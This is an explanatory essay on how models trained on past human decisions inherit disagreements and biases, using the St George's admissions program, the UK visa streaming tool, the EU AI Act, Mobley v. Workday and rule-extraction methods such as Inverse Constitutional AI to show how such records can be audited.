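Some disagreements arise because people consistently apply different sensible norms. Suppose ten support workers handle late refund requests for faulty items still under the manufacturer's warranty. Five always give a refund, because the customer bought the item from the shop. The other five always refuse and send the customer to the manufacturer, who will repair it. If the workers handle equal numbers of requests, a model trained without their identities will predict a refund with probability 0.5. Its loss will be the same as if the workers had flipped coins, even though their identities would be enough to predict every decision.

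The owner can tell consistent disagreement from random slips by giving some workers the same request twice, far enough apart that they don't remember it, and comparing their answers with their colleagues'.

| Cause of disagreement | Same worker agrees with their earlier decision | Two different workers agree |
|---|---|---|
| One norm, with random slips 10% of the time | 82% | 82% |
| Two norms, five workers on each side, no slips | 100% | 44% |

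Real workers will usually show a mixture. If people agree with their own earlier decisions much more often than with each other's, at least part of the disagreement is about the norm or how to interpret it.

Ordinary records rarely contain repeated cases, but training a model on each reviewer's decisions can provide similar evidence. *The Judge Variable* (2025) trained models on the decisions of 13 individual judges and compared them with a general model trained on many judges' decisions. With one machine-learning method, the individual model predicted its own judge's decisions better than the general model did for all 13 judges. With each of two other methods, it did so for 9. The individual models generally did worse on other judges' cases. This suggests that the judges differed in stable ways that a general model averages away, though some of the advantage could also come from differences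 in the kinds of case each judge heard.

Where reviewers are consistent, calling one side wrong requires a standard from outside the record. In *Multilingual Content Moderation*, Ye, Sikka and colleagues (2023) examined 1,000 removed and 1,000 surviving Reddit comments. One classifier had flagged 43 of the surviving comments as offensive, and another had predicted their removal. Most were insults, and the researchers attributed their survival to human error, possibly caused by moderators' biases. But a moderator may never have read them, or the community may tolerate rough language. The disagreement between the classifiers and the record doesn't show which explanation is right.

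A decision is most clearly an error when the person who made it would take it back. For example, few moderators would defend removing a comment because of the word "entrenched". If two reviewers who disagreed stand by their decisions after seeing the same facts and hearing each other's reasons, the organization has two norms and needs to choose between them.

### Ways to train on disputed cases

| Method | What the model learns from | Main weakness |
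|---|---|---|
| Final decision | The last reviewer's decision | The last reviewer may have had more authority, not better judgment |
| Majority | The decision most reviewers made | Needs several reviews of each case and hides a consistent minority |
| Weights for experience | All decisions, with experienced reviewers counting more | Can favor old habits |
| A model of each reviewer | Each person's own decisions | Needs many decisions per person, and somebody has to choose whose to follow |
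| Referral | All decisions, but a person decides the uncertain cases | Takes staff time and misses shared errors |

Using the final decision is the easiest option. It makes sense when the second reviewer had new information, as in a successful appeal, but is much less reliable when the second reviewer just saw the case later.

Majority labels are good at removing slips. If three workers are each right 90% of the time and their slips are independent, their majority is right 97% of the time. For the warranty requests, though, the majority depends entirely on which three workers reviewed the case, so the model would be learning from labels determined by the staff schedule.

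Developers can give experienced reviewers more influence by multiplying each decision's term in the cross-entropy loss by a weight. In *Leveraging Reviewer Experience in Code Review Comment Generation*, Lin, Thongtanunam and colleagues (2024) based the weights on how much of a project's code each reviewer had written or reviewed. Their method produced 29% more applicable comments than CodeReviewer, an earlier model that gave all reviewers equal weight, and identified 129% more functional problems, such as logical flaws. They tested 12 versions, so the largest gains may be partly due to luck. They were also addressing uneven comment quality, which is a different problem from choosing between two opposing decisions.

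When reviewers hold different norms, the weight given to each reviewer's decisions can determine the policy a model learns. Suppose newer workers granted 48 of 60 similar refund requests and long-serving workers granted 10 of 40. With equal weights, the model estimates a 58% chance of a refund, and an agent that picks the likelier decision grants every such request. If the long-serving workers' decisions count double, the estimate falls to 49% and the agent refuses them all. The long-serving workers may know better, or they may be following an outdated norm. A developer who doubles their weight to improve data quality might not realize that it also reverses the shop's policy.

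Modeling each reviewer makes this choice explicit. Alipour and colleagues point to jury learning, which Gordon and colleagues proposed in 2022. A model predicts how each individual would judge a case, and the organization chooses whose predicted judgments to combine. For the warranty requests, the owner would see that five workers would grant a refund and five would refuse, but would still have to choose which five to follow. The model can also reproduce each person's errors as well as their norms, and it needs enough decisions from each reviewer to distinguish a norm from a few mistakes.

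Alipour and colleagues suggest asking several moderators, or a more experienced one, about cases that remain uncertain. A model can help find these cases if it trains on every decision instead of a single label per case, and if its probabilities are roughly right. The shop might let the agent act only when the probability of a refund is below 0.2 or above 0.8. The agent would then grant ordinary late requests for faulty items, where the probability is 0.9, and send the warranty requests, where it is 0.5, to a person.

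If the owner then picks one warranty policy and writes it down, the shop won't need to refer those requests again. But the agent would never refer requests about the refurbished items. It would estimate their chance of a refund at 0.1 and refuse them all.

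## How does a biased record pass its bias on?

If reviewers share a habit of treating one group of people worse, an agent can learn it just as it can learn the invented shop's mistaken rule about refurbished items. In the 1980s, a London medical school passed on such a habit through a program simple enough for investigators to see exactly what it had copied.

### The admissions program at St George's

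St George's Hospital Medical School turned down about three-quarters of its applicants on the written form alone. About 70% of those it interviewed got an offer, so the first screening mattered a lot. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI*, the vice-dean, Geoffrey Franglen, began writing a program in the 1970s to take over this screening. He studied how he and his colleagues screened the forms and tried to make the program imitate them. He hoped to save time and make the screening more consistent.

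Franglen wrote the program's rules and adjusted them until the scores matched the selectors' gradings, whereas a fine-tuned model learns from examples by itself. *A blot on the profession*, a *British Medical Journal* editorial by Lowry and Macpherson (1988), puts the correlation at 90% to 95% by 1979. By 1982 the program did all the initial screening.

The application form didn't ask about race, so the program relied on surname and place of birth. The Commission for Racial Equality, a public body that could investigate breaches of Britain's race relations law, investigated the program and published its findings in 1988. According to IEEE Spectrum, it found that applicants could lose 15 points for having a non-European name and that women lost three points on average. Lowry and Macpherson wrote that the school may have refused interviews to as many as 60 of its 2,000 applicants each year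 purely because of their sex or race. The commission found the school guilty of racial and sexual discrimination but did not serve a formal notice on it. The school later offered places to three people it had rejected.

Joe Collier, a senior lecturer, and his colleague Aggrey Burke reported the program to the commission. In *a racist episode a necessary reminder*, Collier (2020) describes walking past an office in 1986 where an administrator, William Evans, was entering applications. Collier asked Evans to mark one applicant as male and Caucasian, and the program gave a score of 19. When Evans marked the same applicant as female and non-Caucasian, the score was 37. Evans said only the first version would get an interview.

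In this account a high score was bad, so the program added penalty points, whereas IEEE Spectrum describes it as subtracting points. The two accounts agree on the size of the penalty, since the difference of 18 points equals 15 for the name plus three for being a woman. Collier was writing 34 years later and may have known the commission's figures, so the match is only modest confirmation.

Lowry and Macpherson stressed that the program had reproduced the selectors' bias and added none of its own. The high correlation is weaker evidence for this than it seems. A program without the penalties that interviewed those 60 applicants in place of 60 others would have decided 120 cases differently, or 6% of the total. A program could therefore have been somewhat harsher or milder than the selectors toward women and minorities and still have matched them about as well overall. Franglen's program may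 also have made the bias harder to escape, because it applied its rules to everyone, while selectors presumably varied in how they reacted to foreign names.

Several people had a chance to stop the program. Collier writes that a senior committee reviewed it before the school adopted it and saw nothing wrong, and that when Evans raised concerns in 1984, his manager told him to keep them confidential. IEEE Spectrum reports that Franglen reassured an internal review that the rules came from earlier admissions data and would make only a marginal difference. The rules did come from that data, but this only explained where the penalties came from.

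### Why deleting the group field is not enough

An organization that learns of such a bias may delete sex or ethnicity from its record and train a new model, but the bias can persist through a proxy. The program at St George's had no field for race and used surnames instead. Franglen had to write that rule himself, but a trained model can find a proxy without being programmed to.

Suppose the invented shop's customers belong to two equally large groups, A and B, and make the same kinds of late request. Support workers grant 70% of group A's requests and 50% of group B's. The owner deletes the group field, but the record still contains postcodes, and 90% of customers live in a postcode typical of their group. The model finds these refund rates:

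$$\text{A-type postcodes: } 0.9 \times 0.7 + 0.1 \times 0.5 = 0.68$$

$$\text{B-type postcodes: } 0.9 \times 0.5 + 0.1 \times 0.7 = 0.52$$

If the agent grants requests at random at these rates, the results for the two groups are

$$\text{Group A: } 0.9 \times 0.68 + 0.1 \times 0.52 = 0.664$$

$$\text{Group B: } 0.9 \times 0.52 + 0.1 \times 0.68 = 0.536$$

The agent has never seen anyone's group, yet 12.8 of the original 20 percentage points survive. In general, if the postcode identifies the group with accuracy *a* and the original gap is *d*, the surviving gap is

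$$(2a - 1)^2 d$$

The factor 2*a* − 1 appears twice because postcodes blur the difference between the groups both when the model learns the rates and when the agent applies them. If postcodes identified the group only 70% of the time, 3.2 points of the gap would remain. But a record usually contains more than one clue to the group. Adding a second clue as accurate as the postcode, such as a surname, would raise the remaining gap from 12.8 points to 15.6 if the two clues' errors are independent. A language model that reads the customer's whole message may find many more clues.

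The result also depends on how the agent uses the model's estimates.

| Who decides, and how | Group A granted | Group B granted | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support workers | 70% | 50% | 20 points |
| Agent, at random at the learned rates | 66.4% | 53.6% | 12.8 points |
| Agent, grants if the estimate is above 0.5 | 100% | 100% | None |
| Agent, grants if the estimate is above 0.6 | 90% | 10% | 80 points |

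An owner who wants to save money might well choose the higher cutoff. The agent would then grant every request from A-type postcodes and none from B-type ones, a gap four times as large as the one in the workers' decisions.

Keeping the group field during training can work better than deleting it. In this example, a model trained on both fields will learn that the postcode makes no difference within a group. The owner can then average two predictions for each request, one as if the customer were in group A and one as if in group B. Every customer would have a 60% chance of a refund.

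This works because the workers in the example responded to the group itself, but reviewers sometimes respond to the proxy. *Medical school applicants from ethnic minority groups* followed 6,901 people who applied to British medical schools in 1990. After the researchers accounted for qualifications and some other predictors, applicants from ethnic minorities were 1.46 times less likely to be accepted than others. Having a European surname predicted acceptance better than ethnic origin did, which the researchers took as a sign of direct discrimination. A model trained on decisions like these would learn to favor European surnames even if it also had each applicant's ethnicity, so averaging over ethnicity would leave part of the bias in place.

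Models fine-tuned on moderation decisions also learn proxies. For example, some of Kim and colleagues' classifiers reacted to the word "mod" even in harmless comments.

Deleting the group field also makes the bias harder to measure. At St George's, 12% of students had non-European names, compared with 5% at neighboring Westminster Medical School, so St George's looked better. Lowry and Macpherson pointed out that such figures mean little without the proportion among applicants, which nobody had collected. The commission recommended adding a question about racial origin to the national application form so that someone could check whether schools were treating minority applicants fairly.

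### Missing outcomes for refused cases

An owner who distrusts the workers' decisions might train the agent on results instead, by inspecting returned items and teaching it to predict which ones are faulty. But a customer sends an item back only if a support worker grants the refund, so the shop never learns whether the other items were faulty. Researchers call this the problem of *selective labels*, in which past decisions determine which outcomes the record contains. A lender has the same problem because it never learns whether the people it turned down would have repaid.

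Suppose support workers granted 50 of 100 late requests from group B, then inspected the returned items and found 45 faulty. The other 50 customers kept their items, so nobody inspected those. The true fault rate for all 100 could be anywhere from 45%, if none of the kept items were faulty, to 95%, if all of them were. A model trained on the inspected items will estimate 90%. For the refused requests, that may be far too high or slightly too low, and inspecting more items from granted requests won't determine which.

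The shop could grant a random sample of the requests it would normally refuse and inspect the returned items. This is affordable for $20 items but much harder to justify for large loans or surgical training. Comparing strict and lenient workers is cheaper. Suppose the figures above come from strict workers, while lenient ones granted 80 of 100 similar requests and 66 of those items were faulty. The 30 additional refunds brought in about 21 faulty items, so strict workers were probably refusing many customers with a good claim. This comparison assumes that both kinds of worker receive similar requests. The shop also still wouldn't know how many of the 20 requests that even lenient workers refuse involve faulty items.

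### Feedback loops and the UK's visa-sorting tool

Selective labels do more damage when an agent's decisions become the next model's training data. The agent that grants requests only if the estimate is above 0.6 refuses everyone in B-type postcodes, where the estimate is 0.52. If the owner retrains the model on those decisions, the new version will learn that people there never get refunds, and its estimate will fall to nearly zero. Those customers keep their items, so no inspection will ever show that the estimate is wrong.

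Campaigners alleged a similar loop in the "streaming tool", an algorithm the UK Home Office used to sort visa applications. Computer Weekly (2020) reported that it gave each applicant a red, yellow or green risk rating. The Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants, represented by the legal nonprofit Foxglove, challenged the tool in court. The two organizations alleged that the Home Office kept a secret list of suspect nationalities and automatically rated applications from people of those nationalities red. According to the BBC, they said officials examined red applications more skeptically and were much more likely to refuse them.

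The loop came from how the Home Office allegedly maintained the list. *Nikolaus Grubeck and Ciar McAndrew act for JCWI in successful challenge* (2020), by Monckton Chambers, the chambers of JCWI's own barristers, sets out the argument that listing a nationality led to more refusals, and that the refusals then justified keeping it on the list.

One bad year can be enough to start such a loop. Suppose applicants from two countries are equally deserving. Applications from listed countries are rated red, and officials refuse 20% of them, compared with 10% of other applications. A country joins the list if officials refused more than 15% of its applicants the year before. One country happens to have a bad year, with 16% refused. It joins the list, its refusal rate rises to 20%, and it stays on the list indefinitely. The other country remains at 10%. After a few years the statistics seem to show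 a real difference between the countries, even though their applicants were equally deserving. A list that officials update from their own refusal rates has this effect even without machine learning.

The Home Office admitted that it had a list of countries it was more likely to consider a risk, but would not publish it. Government lawyers wrote on August 3, 2020, that the department would stop using the tool pending a redesign, according to UK Human Rights Blog's *Government Scraps Immigration “Streaming Tool” before Judicial Review* (2020). The suspension began on August 7, and the Home Office planned to finish the redesign by October 30. Because the department withdrew the tool before the judicial review, no court decided whether the tool discriminated unlawfully or whether the loop worked as JCWI described. Checking JCWI's description would require each year's list, the refusal rates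 behind it, and a comparison with similar applicants from countries just below the cutoff.

### Is a biased model easier to catch than a biased person?

Kleinberg, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Sunstein argued in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2018) that algorithms could make discrimination easier to detect. People who discriminate may hide their reasons or not know them, but an investigator can examine an algorithm's training data, check what its developers trained it to predict, and run it again on altered cases. They said this depends on regulation that requires organizations to keep the materials investigators need and hand them over.

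St George's supports their argument. Before he saw the program, Collier had written several letters asking the dean how the school selected students, and the one reply did not address his concerns. The dean told him in a corridor that he wouldn't understand the program. Then Collier had someone change two fields on a screen, and he had evidence within minutes. Interviews with the selectors could not have produced that evidence, because a selector can't reread an application under a different name with no memory of the first reading. IEEE Spectrum argues that discrimination was rampant in British universities and that St George's was caught only because it had put its biases into a program.

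But anyone with access could have run this test years earlier, and Collier came across the program by chance. Lowry and Macpherson reported that many staff did not know what the program contained, and that those who did know failed to report the bias. Being able to test a model therefore gives little protection unless someone is responsible for testing it.

A comparable investigation of a modern agent would need more than a few minutes at a keyboard. The investigator would need:

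- the version of the model that made the decisions, with its instructions;
- the complete input for each case, including any past cases that retrieval added on that day;
- permission to run many altered cases;
- the feedback record, and an account of how developers chose and labeled the training examples;
- the group each person belongs to, or a reliable way to estimate it.

An internal auditor could get most of this if the organization had saved it. A rejected applicant normally has none of it and would need a regulator or a court to get it. Investigators could read Franglen's penalties in the program itself, but to find a penalty learned through fine-tuning, they have to test the model, for example with paired cases.

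### What the EU's AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act will make this kind of checking a legal duty for some systems. Article 10 sets standards for the data used to develop *high-risk* systems, which include software for admitting students, screening job applicants, assessing people's credit and examining visa applications. Data for training, validation and testing must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, to the best extent possible, complete and free of errors (quoted in Davenport, 2025, *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act*). Providers, the companies that develop such systems, must also have practices for detecting, preventing and correcting biases that are likely to endanger health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination.

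The duty about bias matters more here than the one about errors. Even if the selectors' gradings at St George's had recorded their decisions completely and accurately, a model trained on them would still have learned to discriminate. As reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, one of the recitals, the explanatory passages that precede the Act's articles, warns of both problems described above: bias in historical data, and feedback loops in which a system's outputs influence its later inputs.

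*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended Article 10 in July 2026 and moved the rules on using sensitive data into a new Article 4a. Providers of high-risk systems may exceptionally use data such as ethnic origin to detect and correct bias, but only if other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough. They must restrict access to the sensitive data, keep it from other parties and delete it once they have corrected the bias. The new article extends this permission to organizations that use high-risk systems, and to developers and users of other AI systems, but does not oblige them to look for bias. Like the commission's proposed question on racial origin, it addresses the difficulty that people can't compare how a system treats different groups without knowing who belongs to each.

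Article 10's duties don't apply yet. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act*, which its research service updated in October 2026, they start on December 2, 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and admissions, and on August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Lawmakers postponed the dates partly because the technical standards were late. By October 2026, only one harmonized standard, on quality management, had appeared, and the others were still in development.

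The Act probably won't cover most agents that learn from code reviews or refund records, since these uses are not on the high-risk list. Even for high-risk uses, it is unclear how the Act applies to retrieval. For systems developed without training a model, Article 10 applies only to the testing data. An employer that puts past hiring decisions in an existing model's input has not trained a model on them in the usual sense, though the model may follow the bias in those decisions as closely as if it had been trained on them.

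### Where Mobley v. Workday stands

In the United States, *Mobley v. Workday* concerns a software company's responsibility for decisions its customers make. Job applicants allege that AI features in Workday's hiring software discriminated against them by race, sex, age and disability. No court has found that the software discriminated against anyone, or that it learned to do so from past hiring decisions. The rulings so far address which claims can go ahead and who can join them.

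In May 2025, Judge Rita Lin of the federal court for the Northern District of California preliminarily allowed the age claim to proceed as a collective action, so that other applicants could be told about it and join. More than 15,000 people have joined. In June 2026, the court refused to dismiss further claims (Sellers, 2026, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*). The claims fall under California law and could proceed because Workday has its headquarters there, according to Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit*. The refusal lets the case continue but does not establish that the allegations are true.

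On November 10, 2026, Workday asked the judge to break up the age collective and to reject the applicants' request to sue as nationwide classes. In the two filings, which Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarizes, Workday argues that its customers make the hiring decisions and choose whether to switch on the disputed features, and that there is no evidence its AI scored most of the people who joined the collective. It adds that two companies built the three features and trained them on different data. If so, testing one feature would not show whether the others are biased.

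Workday also argues that the applicants' expert did not analyze age, because the data obtained for the lawsuit doesn't include it. This is a gap in the applicants' evidence but doesn't show that the software treats older people fairly. Without ages, or a proxy such as graduation dates, neither side can compare how often the features favored older and younger applicants.

Another of Workday's arguments is weaker. It points out that applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. But people who join a lawsuit over rejections will report rejections from both kinds of employer. A useful comparison would use the success rates of all applicants, by age, at employers with and without the features. Judge Lin is due to hear both motions on March 9, 2027.

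## How can the record be audited before it is used?

An organization can look for unwanted norms in its record before any agent learns them. One way is to turn past decisions into readable rules, then test how well the rules reproduce the decisions. Kim and colleagues did part of this for Reddit by scoring phrases, but a high score for a phrase such as "Sonic" is not a rule people can approve or reject.

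### How Inverse Constitutional AI finds rules

Constitutional AI is a training method from 2022 in which a model judges responses by a written list of principles, called a constitution. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) reverses this by starting with choices people had already made between pairs of AI responses and searching for a short list of principles that would lead a model to the same choices.

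Let y_i be the choice a person made in case i, and ŷ_i(c) the choice a model makes when it is given the list of principles c. The *reconstruction accuracy* of the list is the share of the N past choices that it reproduces:

$$A(c) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[\hat{y}_i(c) = y_i]$$

The term in the sum is 1 if the two choices match and 0 if they don't. The goal is to find the list with the highest accuracy among lists of at most n principles. Nobody can try every possible list, so the researchers built one in five steps:

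1. A language model reads one comparison, including the person's choice, and proposes principles that would explain it, such as "select the more polite output". It does this under two sets of instructions, to produce a wider range of principles.
2. Software converts each principle into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and groups similar principles together.
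3. The software keeps one principle at random from each group.
4. A model applies each remaining principle to the comparisons. It answers that the principle favors the first response, favors the second, or is not relevant, and software checks these answers against people's choices.
5. The software discards principles that don't help, along with any that apply to less than 10% of the comparisons. It ranks the rest by correct answers minus incorrect ones and keeps the top few, usually five.

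A model then decides each comparison using the finished list, which gives the reconstruction accuracy.

The testing in steps 4 and 5 is essential because a model can easily produce an explanation that sounds right for one choice but is wrong for most others. When Findeis and colleagues skipped the testing and picked principles at random from the groups, accuracy fell by 23 to 53 percentage points across four experiments.

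### How well did the rules reproduce people's choices?

The table compares a model that simply picked the better response with one that followed the extracted principles. The first three rows show results with GPT-3.5-Turbo, and the others show results with GPT-4o. AlpacaEval is a public set of human choices between AI responses to instructions.

| Choices to reproduce | Without principles | With principles |
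|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary tastes, such as cats over dogs | 38% | 87% |
| Truthful, helpful and polite responses | 100% | 92% |
| The same choices, reversed | 0% | 84% |
| AlpacaEval | 73% | 68% |
| AlpacaEval, reversed | 27% | 66% |
| PRISM, people from one region who favored the model Mistral 7B | 58% | 77% |
| PRISM, people from another region who disliked the model Llama 2 7B | 57% | 61% |

Only the AlpacaEval rows tested the principles on cases that had not been used to find them. GPT-4o reproduced 73% of people's choices on those cases without any principles, so its accuracy with them is little evidence of whether they are the right ones. The reversed version is a harder test, and the principles did much better on it than a small reward model fine-tuned on the same data, which scored 38%. But reversing all of GPT-4o's own choices would have scored 72%, so the principles may have worked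 partly by indicating that people wanted the opposite of what GPT-4o would normally pick.

The PRISM results are the most relevant to an audit because they show that rules can differ between groups. Principles from the first group reproduced only 38% of the second group's choices, which is worse than guessing. The first group's principles favored concise responses, while the second group's often favored more detail. However, the researchers used only 30 comparisons from the first group and 80 from the second, all chosen because they involved the model that the group liked or disliked. The principles may explain those choices but not either group's general taste.

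Findeis and colleagues also searched for biases by generating 400 candidate principles from 1,000 comparisons, picking out the suspicious ones by hand and testing them on about 13,000 other comparisons. A principle favoring "overly lengthy" responses matched 57% of the choices it applied to on Chatbot Arena, a website where the public compares AI models, and 58% in PRISM. A principle favoring neutrality over information matched 58% in PRISM but 41% on Chatbot Arena, so people there tended to choose the opposite.

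The search found no direct evidence of bias about gender or minorities. The researchers warn that this does not rule out such bias, because it may affect only a few cases and their method favors principles that apply widely.

### Extracting rules from the refund record

The invented refund record has one decision per request instead of a choice between two responses. To adapt the method, the owner could have a model propose rules that might explain each decision, then test whether each rule implies "grant", "refuse" or "not relevant" for other requests.

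The owner should examine the 1,000 late requests separately, because running this on the whole record would hide the problem. Suppose support workers granted all 9,000 requests that arrived on time. "Grant everything" would then reproduce 95.6% of the record, and the owner might stop there. The 10% filter would also remove any exception that covers only some of the late requests, since they make up exactly 10% of the record.

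| Rule for late requests | Matches before the change (600 requests) | Matches after the change (400 requests) | Reconstruction accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grant all | 480 | 80 | 56% |
| Refuse all | 120 | 320 | 44% |
| Grant before the change, refuse after it | 480 | 320 | 80% |

The third rule shows that the shop's practice changed, but the method might never propose it. In step 1, the model normally sees one case at a time, and no single request shows the change. The model would probably propose "grant late requests" for some cases and "refuse late requests" for others. The first gives 120 more correct answers than incorrect ones, so it would pass the filter, and the second would not. The method would then present the former manager's holiday extension to the owner as the shop's current norm.

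If practice changed partway through the record, extracting rules separately from the earlier and later requests would reveal the change, because the two lists would contradict each other. An owner who doesn't know when practice changed could divide the record into quarters and look for the point where the rules change.

The dated rule still doesn't match 200 decisions. Of these, 80 are recent refunds, which are a good place to look for exceptions that current support workers make.

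### Finding the differences before naming them

Inverse Constitutional AI can test only the principles that a model proposes. *What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) instead uses statistics to find how responses differ, then uses a language model to describe the differences.

They first converted both responses in each comparison into embeddings and subtracted one from the other, which gave a list of 1,536 numbers that a reader can't interpret. They then trained a *sparse autoencoder*, a small neural network that learns a set of features and rebuilds each list from only a few of them. It learned 32 features and used about four per comparison. Because the network can use so few for each comparison, each feature tends to capture one recurring difference, such as whether a response contains emojis.

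A language model next described what distinguished the responses in five comparisons where a feature was strong. To check the description, another model applied it to 300 other comparisons. The researchers kept the feature only if the second model's answers were significantly correlated with the feature's actual values.

Finally, they estimated how each feature was related to people's choices:

$$P(\text{A preferred}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\alpha + \beta_j z_j + \gamma \ell)}}$$

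Here z_j is the amount of feature j in response A minus the amount in response B, and ℓ is the difference in their word counts. A positive β_j means that people tended to choose responses with more of feature j, after accounting for length.

The choices are used only in this last step. The earlier steps show which preferences a dataset can reveal, since some kinds of case may never come up in it.

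Across seven datasets, the features from Movva and colleagues' method achieved about two-thirds of a fine-tuned reward model's improvement over chance. On one dataset they achieved only 30% of it, so short explanations may not capture some records well. The researchers compared their top ten features with the top ten principles from Inverse Constitutional AI on each of five datasets. Of the 50 from each method, 43 features and 28 principles significantly predicted people's choices. When the researchers analyzed both sets together, 34 features and 21 principles remained significant, so each method found patterns that the other missed.

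One pattern that only the new method found was a safety problem. On Chatbot Arena, a response that refused the user's request was 31 percentage points less likely to win, and the winning response had often complied with a toxic request. The researchers reversed the recorded choice in the 1,000 comparisons where this pattern was strongest, then trained a reward model on the corrected data. Its score on a safety test rose from 8.9% to 46.2% (guessing would score 25%), and its other scores did not change significantly. This is good evidence that correcting a record before training can remove an unwanted norm, at least from a reward model.

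A description can still mislead someone who doesn't read the cases behind it. In another dataset, responses that emphasized environmental sustainability were 34 points less likely to win. Yet 75% of the people who made the choices described themselves as politically center or left. When the researchers read the conversations, they found sustainability was usually irrelevant to the question. A company that inferred the norm "avoid mentioning sustainability" from a record like this would be misreading it.

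The method is less suitable for code review. Movva and colleagues excluded math and coding questions because embeddings are unlikely to capture whether an answer is correct.

### Why a rule that fits may not be the reason

A rule can reproduce decisions without having caused them. Suppose return postage became more expensive in the month the shop's manager left. The rule "grant before the change, refuse after it" would still score 80%, whether support workers were following a new manager or trying to save on postage. The owner could find out which by asking them, or by having them decide invented requests that differ only in the cost of postage.

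Findeis et al. and Movva et al. both acknowledge that their methods find correlations, not causes. They also point out that a harmful rule matters even if no reviewer consciously followed it, because a model trained on the decisions may learn it.

Asking other people whether the proposed reasons make sense may not be enough to check them. Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou (2025), in *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings*, had GPT-4o suggest reasons for 18,319 choices on Chatbot Arena. They merged its 4,469 different reasons into 230 categories, then kept the 21 that appeared in at least 1% of the data. These 21 categories cover more than 89% of the reasons GPT-4o suggested, but that figure doesn't measure how well they predict people's choices.

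When the researchers then asked 50 people why somebody else had preferred a response, the 50 selected GPT-4o's reason more than 70% of the time. But like the observers in Nisbett and Wilson's study, they were guessing what would plausibly influence a judgment they hadn't made. Their agreement shows that the reasons are believable.

### When several sets of rules fit equally well

In *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) used two models to extract principles from PRISM. The two lists reproduced 65.7% and 66.0% of held-out choices but had little in common. DeepSeek v3.1's list included expressing understanding of the user's concern and staying in character, while GPT-4o-mini's included practical advice on cash flow and avoiding mention of previous recipe failures.

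Some of these principles are so narrow that they may fit by luck. In one test on AlpacaEval, at least half of the 30 selected principles applied to no more than about two of the 520 comparisons used to select them. The 30 principles averaged 88% accuracy on those comparisons but 59% on new ones.

The refund record could produce a similar tie. Suppose "refund faulty items" and "refund items under $50" each reproduce 370 of the shop's 400 recent decisions, and the two rules disagree about 40 requests. Exactly one rule matches the support worker's decision on each of those 40, and since the total scores are equal, each rule must match 20 of them. The owner can't use the scores to choose between the rules, but can read the 40 requests and decide which of those customers should have had a refund.

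### How much does the model add?

Clifford and colleagues argue that a list of principles is incomplete until someone specifies how to apply it. They distinguish three jobs: proposing principles, judging what each one implies for a case, and combining those judgments into a decision. They used three datasets and six models to test how much the results depend on who or what does each job.

One test kept the principles fixed and compared two ways of combining them into decisions. In one, a language model read the whole list and decided. In the other, each principle that applied got one vote and the majority won. The two methods reached the same decision only 73% of the time. The language model reproduced 64.5% of held-out choices and the majority vote 60.7%.

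The researchers suggest that the language model may use its own preferences where the principles are vague or missing. If so, some of its accuracy doesn't come from the list. The AlpacaEval results fit this, since GPT-4o did better there with no principles.

A revised method, ICAI+, produced clearer principles by discarding weak ones early and having a model rewrite mediocre ones after seeing where they had succeeded and failed. With the clearer principles, agreement between the two ways of combining principles rose to 78%, and the accuracy of the majority vote rose to 64.6%, close to the language model's 65.5%.

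The models also interpreted individual principles differently. When two models judged that the same principle applied to a comparison, they agreed on which response it favored only about 72% of the time, and ICAI+ barely reduced this disagreement. Part of the disagreement is random, since a single model asked twice agreed with itself 80.5% of the time, but part comes from differences in interpretation.

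An owner can limit the model's influence by turning rules into ordinary code where possible. For example, code can apply the rule "Refuse if the request is late and the item is not faulty" without interpretation once someone has recorded whether the item is faulty. For rules that do need interpretation, the owner should also measure how many decisions the model reproduces without being given the rules.

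The model that proposes principles may be biased too. Findeis and colleagues replaced their usual instructions with a single neutral request for one principle. Accuracy fell by 3 to 5 points on the truthful and polite choices and on the arbitrary tastes, but by 22 points on the reversed choices, where the right principles favor false, useless and rude responses. The size of the larger drop is uncertain because results for the reversed choices varied widely between runs. Still, a model may be less likely to suggest a principle it was trained to avoid.

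This could be a serious weakness in an audit for discrimination. If a refusal depended on a customer's surname, a model may suggest that it was due to missing packaging. The owner doesn't have to wait for the model to propose the discriminatory rule, because anyone can write "refuse customers with foreign surnames" by hand and add it to the rules tested in step 4.

### A procedure for auditing a record

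These methods could form part of a wider audit. The table lists the steps and how far researchers have tested each one.

| Step | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Set some cases aside for a final test | Standard practice, including in the AlpacaEval experiments |
| Split the rest by date | Proposed; none of these studies tried it |
| Split by reviewer | Movva and colleagues measured differences between individuals |
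| Split by affected group | Partly tested, on groups of people who made choices, not people affected by them |
| Extract rules from each part | Tested on choices between AI responses, not on refund or moderation decisions |
| Compare the rules with written policy | Researchers have compared Reddit's norms with its posted rules |
| Have accountable people decide what to do with each rule | Proposed |
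| Test the approved rules on the cases set aside | Tested for reproducing old choices, but not for rules that people have corrected |

None of these studies carried out the whole procedure on an organization's own record.

Splitting the record by reviewer can reveal a minority view that a combined list of norms would miss. Movva and colleagues found that people in one dataset strongly preferred lists to paragraphs overall, but estimated that 18% preferred paragraphs. This preference also varied with age, education and gender.

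Giving reviewers the same case twice can show whether they are consistent. Ghafouri and colleagues also propose rewording some cases, because a reviewer whose answer changes with the wording may not have a settled standard. The organization also needs to ask reviewers what they think the criteria mean, because two reviewers can each be consistent while one takes "helpful" to mean informative and the other takes it to mean kind.

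When splitting by affected group, the owner should compare how well the same rule fits each group, as well as which rules appear. In the earlier example with two groups of customers, "grant late requests" would reproduce 70% of the decisions for group A and 50% for group B, a difference that can't be seen from the rule's wording.

It is better to make these splits one at a time. Dividing the 1,000 late requests by two periods, ten support workers and two groups would leave an average of 25 in each part. A useless rule that is right half the time has about a 2% chance of matching at least 18 of 25 decisions. If the owner tested 100 such rules, about two would appear at least 72% accurate.

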